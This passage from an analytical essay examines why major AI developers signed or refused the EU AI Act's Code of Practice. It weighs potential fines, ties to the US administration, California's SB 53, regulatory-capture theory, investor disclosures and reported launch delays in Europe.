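| EU share of revenue | 20%, a rough assumption | At most a third | 75%, a rough assumption |
| Maximum fine as a share of EU revenue | 15% | At least 9% | 4% |

The turnover figures come from Meta (2026) and, for Anthropic, from Daily Sabah. Eastmoney reports that Anthropic earned about a third of its 2025 revenue outside the United States, so its EU revenue was at most about $1.5 billion. The actual figure is lower because that third also includes Britain, Japan and other countries outside the EU, so the fine would be more than 9% of Anthropic's EU revenue.

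Even the maximum fine would not justify Meta leaving Europe. The company made an operating profit of about $83 billion in 2025, or 41% of revenue. If Europe supplies a fifth of revenue and is as profitable as the rest of the business, the maximum fine would equal a little over a third of one year's European profit. Meta lost three times as much as the maximum fine in 2025 on Reality Labs, its virtual-reality and wearables division.

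It could still make sense for Meta to keep a particular model out of Europe. The maximum fine depends on the company's total turnover, which includes all the advertising on Facebook and Instagram and very little from selling access to models. Meta therefore risks a fine of up to $6 billion over a product with small direct sales in the EU, whereas Anthropic's turnover comes almost entirely from its models.

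Fear of fines alone does not explain which companies signed the code of practice. Google and Meta had the strongest reasons to fear them, because advertising revenue raises the maximum fine each could face, but only Google signed. Meta gave up the credit that signatories get when the Commission sets a fine, even though its potential fine is far larger than that of most companies that signed.

The maximum fine Anthropic faces is about to rise steeply. Its revenue was $16.29 billion in the first half of 2026, and the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts its third-quarter revenue at $16.8 billion. If the fourth quarter only matches the third, revenue for 2026 will be about $50 billion and the maximum fine about $1.5 billion, eleven times what it is now. Any proceedings the Commission opens this winter are unlikely to end before the higher maximum applies.

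At that level, the EU's largest possible fine would roughly equal what Anthropic agreed to pay the authors. When Anthropic signed the Code, the authors' lawsuit was a much greater financial danger than a fine, which may be another reason companies said so little about fines.

### Washington and California

The US government opposed the Code, but the companies closest to the Trump administration were not the most likely to refuse it. OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Amazon all had good relations with the White House in July 2025, and all four signed. Musk had fallen out publicly with Trump the month before, and his company rejected two chapters.

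Meta, by contrast, was the only major US developer that had not accepted federal model reviews by June 2026. According to *The US is pressing Meta to let it review its AI* (Stanciuc, 2026), an executive order that Trump signed that month invites developers to give the government their most capable models for up to 30 days before trusted partners receive them.

Anthropic fits the prediction from the other side, since it had difficult relations with the administration and signed. It does depend on Washington's goodwill. In the prospectus it filed in October 2026 to sell shares to the public, it warned that its views on AI safety could bring "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety*). But a single company is weak support for the explanation, especially since Anthropic's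 own safety policy also gave it a reason to sign.

If the US administration is ready to defend American companies against fines, each of them risks less by refusing to cooperate, but this cannot explain why Meta chose differently from Google and Microsoft, because the protection would cover all three equally. Michael McNamara, an Irish member of the European Parliament, told Bertuzzi that the danger was that Washington would treat enforcement as "an attack on US commercial interests".

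A company that complies with California's SB 53 has already done part of the work the EU rules require. Anthropic probably uses one framework for both laws. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025) reports that Anthropic was the first major developer to publish its plan for complying with SB 53.

California's SB 53 could not have caused the original signatures, because it was still a bill in July 2025 and took effect on 1 January 2026. It later reduced the extra work Meta would need to do to comply with the safety chapter, but Meta still did not sign. California's penalties, at up to $1 million per violation, are far lower than the EU's. The overlap between the two sets of rules saves companies some paperwork but does little to reduce their legal risk in Europe.

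xAI's response to California's law on training data supports the same conclusion. The law might have made the EU's public summary easier to produce, but xAI sued to overturn it.

### Do large companies gain from the rules?

Economists have long suspected that established companies welcome regulation that burdens newcomers. In his classic 1971 paper, *The Theory of Economic Regulation*, George Stigler argued that industries often acquire regulation and shape it for their own benefit, partly because rules can keep new competitors out. Political scientists call the result "regulatory capture", meaning that an agency serves the companies it is supposed to supervise.

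The theory predicts that large companies would sign the Code and small ones would object. But Meta did not sign, although few companies could better afford the compliance staff, and Mistral, a much smaller company, did. More than a dozen other small developers also signed, though most of them could ignore the safety chapter.

The theory is more useful for explaining the companies' lobbying than their decisions to sign. Google and Microsoft asked for weaker duties, which would have lowered any barrier to newcomers, though a company can still benefit from a rule it opposed. Anthropic comes closest to the pattern Stigler described, because it has supported binding rules that resemble its own policy.

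Research on the EU also suggests that companies lose more often than critics assume. *Interest Group Success in the European Union* (2015), by Andreas Dür, Patrick Bernhagen and David Marshall, examined 70 EU legislative proposals and found that business groups were less successful than citizens' groups. It attributed this largely to business defending the status quo against a Commission and Parliament that wanted new rules. The AI Act broadly fits this account, since its final rules for models were stricter than the Commission's first proposal. The Code fits it less well, because its drafters needed companies to sign it and so had a reason to satisfy them that ordinary legislators lack.

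Lobbying can also work by shaping what officials regard as the problem. Kevin Wei, Carson Ezell and colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024). Fifteen mentioned agenda-setting as a way for companies to influence regulation, and 13 mentioned direct advocacy. These figures reflect expert opinion and do not measure how often lobbying succeeds, but they suggest a reason to sign that no company has given. Signatories can attend the Signatory Taskforce and help define good practice, while Meta gave up its seat by not signing. The seat is probably worth little by itself, because the Taskforce cannot change the rules. Regular contact with the officials who will judge a company's compliance may be worth more.

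Recent papers on AI regulation mention lobbying but do not test its effect. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), which compares several systems of AI governance, notes that American advocacy for deregulation has influenced the EU's priorities in implementing the Act. It does not measure this influence or separate the US government's role from that of companies. Its criticism that the Act relies heavily on self-assessment is more useful here, because self-assessment lets any company, including Meta, sign without giving up much control.

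*Sovereign Large Language Models* (2025) collects executives' comments on the Act. Werner Vogels, Amazon's chief technology officer, warned that excessive restrictions could drive innovation out of Europe, and compared the Act to the GDPR, which he considers too complicated. LeCun, then at Meta, thought strict rules premature because AI was still far from surpassing human intelligence. Amazon signed all three chapters of the Code of Practice and Meta signed none, so public criticism from a company's executives did not predict whether it would sign.

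### What companies tell investors

Companies describe regulation differently to lawmakers and to shareholders. When Kaplan criticised the Code, he wanted Europe to change its approach. In a stock-market filing, a company must disclose risks that could hurt its business, and investors may sue if it leaves out a serious one. Lawyers therefore tend to list too many risks, and the space they give each one is a rough guide to how much it worries the company.

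Meta's report to investors for the first quarter of 2026 suggests that the AI Act worried the company much less than Kaplan's words implied. The report mentions the Act in parentheses, as an example of new legal frameworks for AI, and again in a long list of laws that require staff and money. Meta said it might have to spend resources on adapting and "adjust our offerings in certain jurisdictions", but it did not repeat Kaplan's claim that the rules would throttle the development of AI in Europe.

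Meta was much more specific about other European laws. It warned that it might be unable to offer Facebook and Instagram in Europe if the EU's highest court struck down the agreement that lets companies send Europeans' data to the United States. It also wrote that further changes to its advertising model could have "a significant impact to our European business and revenue".

The contrast has two innocent explanations. Meta filed the report in April 2026, before the Commission could fine model providers. And a law can seriously hamper a company's AI researchers without much affecting shareholders whose income comes from advertising. Even so, the filing makes it hard to believe that Meta saw the Act as a major threat to its business, and more plausible that Kaplan's post was partly about European regulation in general.

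Anthropic's statements to the public and to investors also differ, though less sharply. In public, it presented the Code as a way to combine safety with innovation. In its prospectus, it said that changing AI laws make it uncertain how it can develop and sell its models. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* counts more than 90 pages of risk factors, in which the company also admitted that it cannot guarantee its safeguards will be adequate. These disclosures do not contradict its support for the Code, since a company can favour a rule and still expect it to cost money.

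Mowshowitz sees a larger gap between the prospectus and Anthropic's usual message. He thinks the company played down both the dangers of AI and what it would give up for safety, and that it wants to slow frontier development only if the whole industry does. He is a critic who worries about AI more than most investors do. If he is right, Anthropic has a clear commercial reason to support binding rules, because they would make rivals bear the same costs.

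The company's legal form may matter too. Anthropic states in its *Form S-1* (2026) that it is a public benefit corporation, which must balance its shareholders' financial interests against its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly. That gives its managers more freedom to accept financial costs for safety, but it does not oblige them to sign the Code, which OpenAI and Google also signed.

### Have the rules delayed launches in Europe?

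Google and other companies have warned that the rules will delay AI in Europe. This is plausible because the safety chapter requires companies to finish certain tasks before release. But most of the well-known delays happened before the model rules began to apply on 2 August 2025.

| Product | Launch elsewhere | Launch in the EU | Main reason given or reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's Bard chatbot | March 2023 | July 2023 | Questions from Ireland's privacy regulator |
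| Meta AI | September 2023 | March 2025 | Privacy law |
| Multimodal Llama | 2024 | Withheld | Unpredictable regulation, chiefly privacy |
| Apple Intelligence on iPhones | October 2024 | Spring 2025 | The Digital Markets Act |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | Same day | No delay |
| Muse Spark | April 2026 | Same day | No delay |

The AI Act's duties did not yet exist, so they could not have directly caused any of the four delays. Companies might have held products back in anticipation, but the reasons they gave concerned other laws. EU regulation did delay products for European users, so the industry's general complaint has some basis, but these delays don't support a complaint about the AI Act.

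The two launches without a delay came from OpenAI, which signed the Code, and Meta, which did not. They show that the rules do not make delays inevitable, though two launches can't show that delays never happen.

The largest interruption of 2026 was unrelated to the AI Act. Anthropic took Fable and Mythos offline in June after an American order.

Meta told investors that its efforts to comply with privacy rules have hurt its ability to launch products on time, and will continue to. The most demanding part of those efforts comes from an agreement with the US Federal Trade Commission, so that agreement may be part of the reason when a Meta product reaches Europe late.

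A proper test would compare the gap between each company's American and European launches before and after August 2025, and would separate new models from new features. It would also have to account for translation, limited computing capacity and commercial priorities, which can delay a launch. It would still miss cases where a company postpones a release everywhere until it has finished the paperwork for Europe, because the launches would then happen at the same time. Evidence of delays caused by the AI Act is thin so far. The Commission has been able to impose fines only since August 2026, and companies may become more careful after the first one.

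### What nine companies can and cannot show

With nine companies and eight possible explanations, it is easy to find a mixture of causes that fits every company perfectly, so such a fit would be very weak evidence. Even if each explanation is reduced to a yes or a no, there are 256 possible combinations, and nine companies can cover at most nine. Only Meta refused outright, so any trait unique to Meta will look like the reason for its refusal.

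Founder control only partly fits the pattern of responses. Meta and xAI, which rejected all or part of the Code, are the two companies where one founder can overrule almost everybody. Zuckerberg holds a majority of the votes at Meta, as the company told investors, and Musk runs xAI. But Altman, Mensch and Amodei are also founders, and they signed. So did Google, whose two founders still control most of its votes. The pattern might reflect Zuckerberg's and Musk's personalities more than corporate control.

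The explanations also overlap. Companies that sell to businesses tend to have compliance departments and written policies, so it is hard to tell whether the customers or the policies made signing easy. Some traits also changed after July 2025, and a trait a company acquired in 2026 cannot explain what it did in 2025.

The companies' public statements are not reliable evidence of why they responded differently. OpenAI and Anthropic did not mention copyright when they announced that they would sign, and Google and Meta's Joel Kaplan criticised the Code without citing a clause. A company has reasons to say it signed on principle or refused out of concern for Europe, whatever its managers discussed in private. Minutes of those discussions would be better evidence than any outside comparison of the companies, and a court case or an investigation might force their disclosure.
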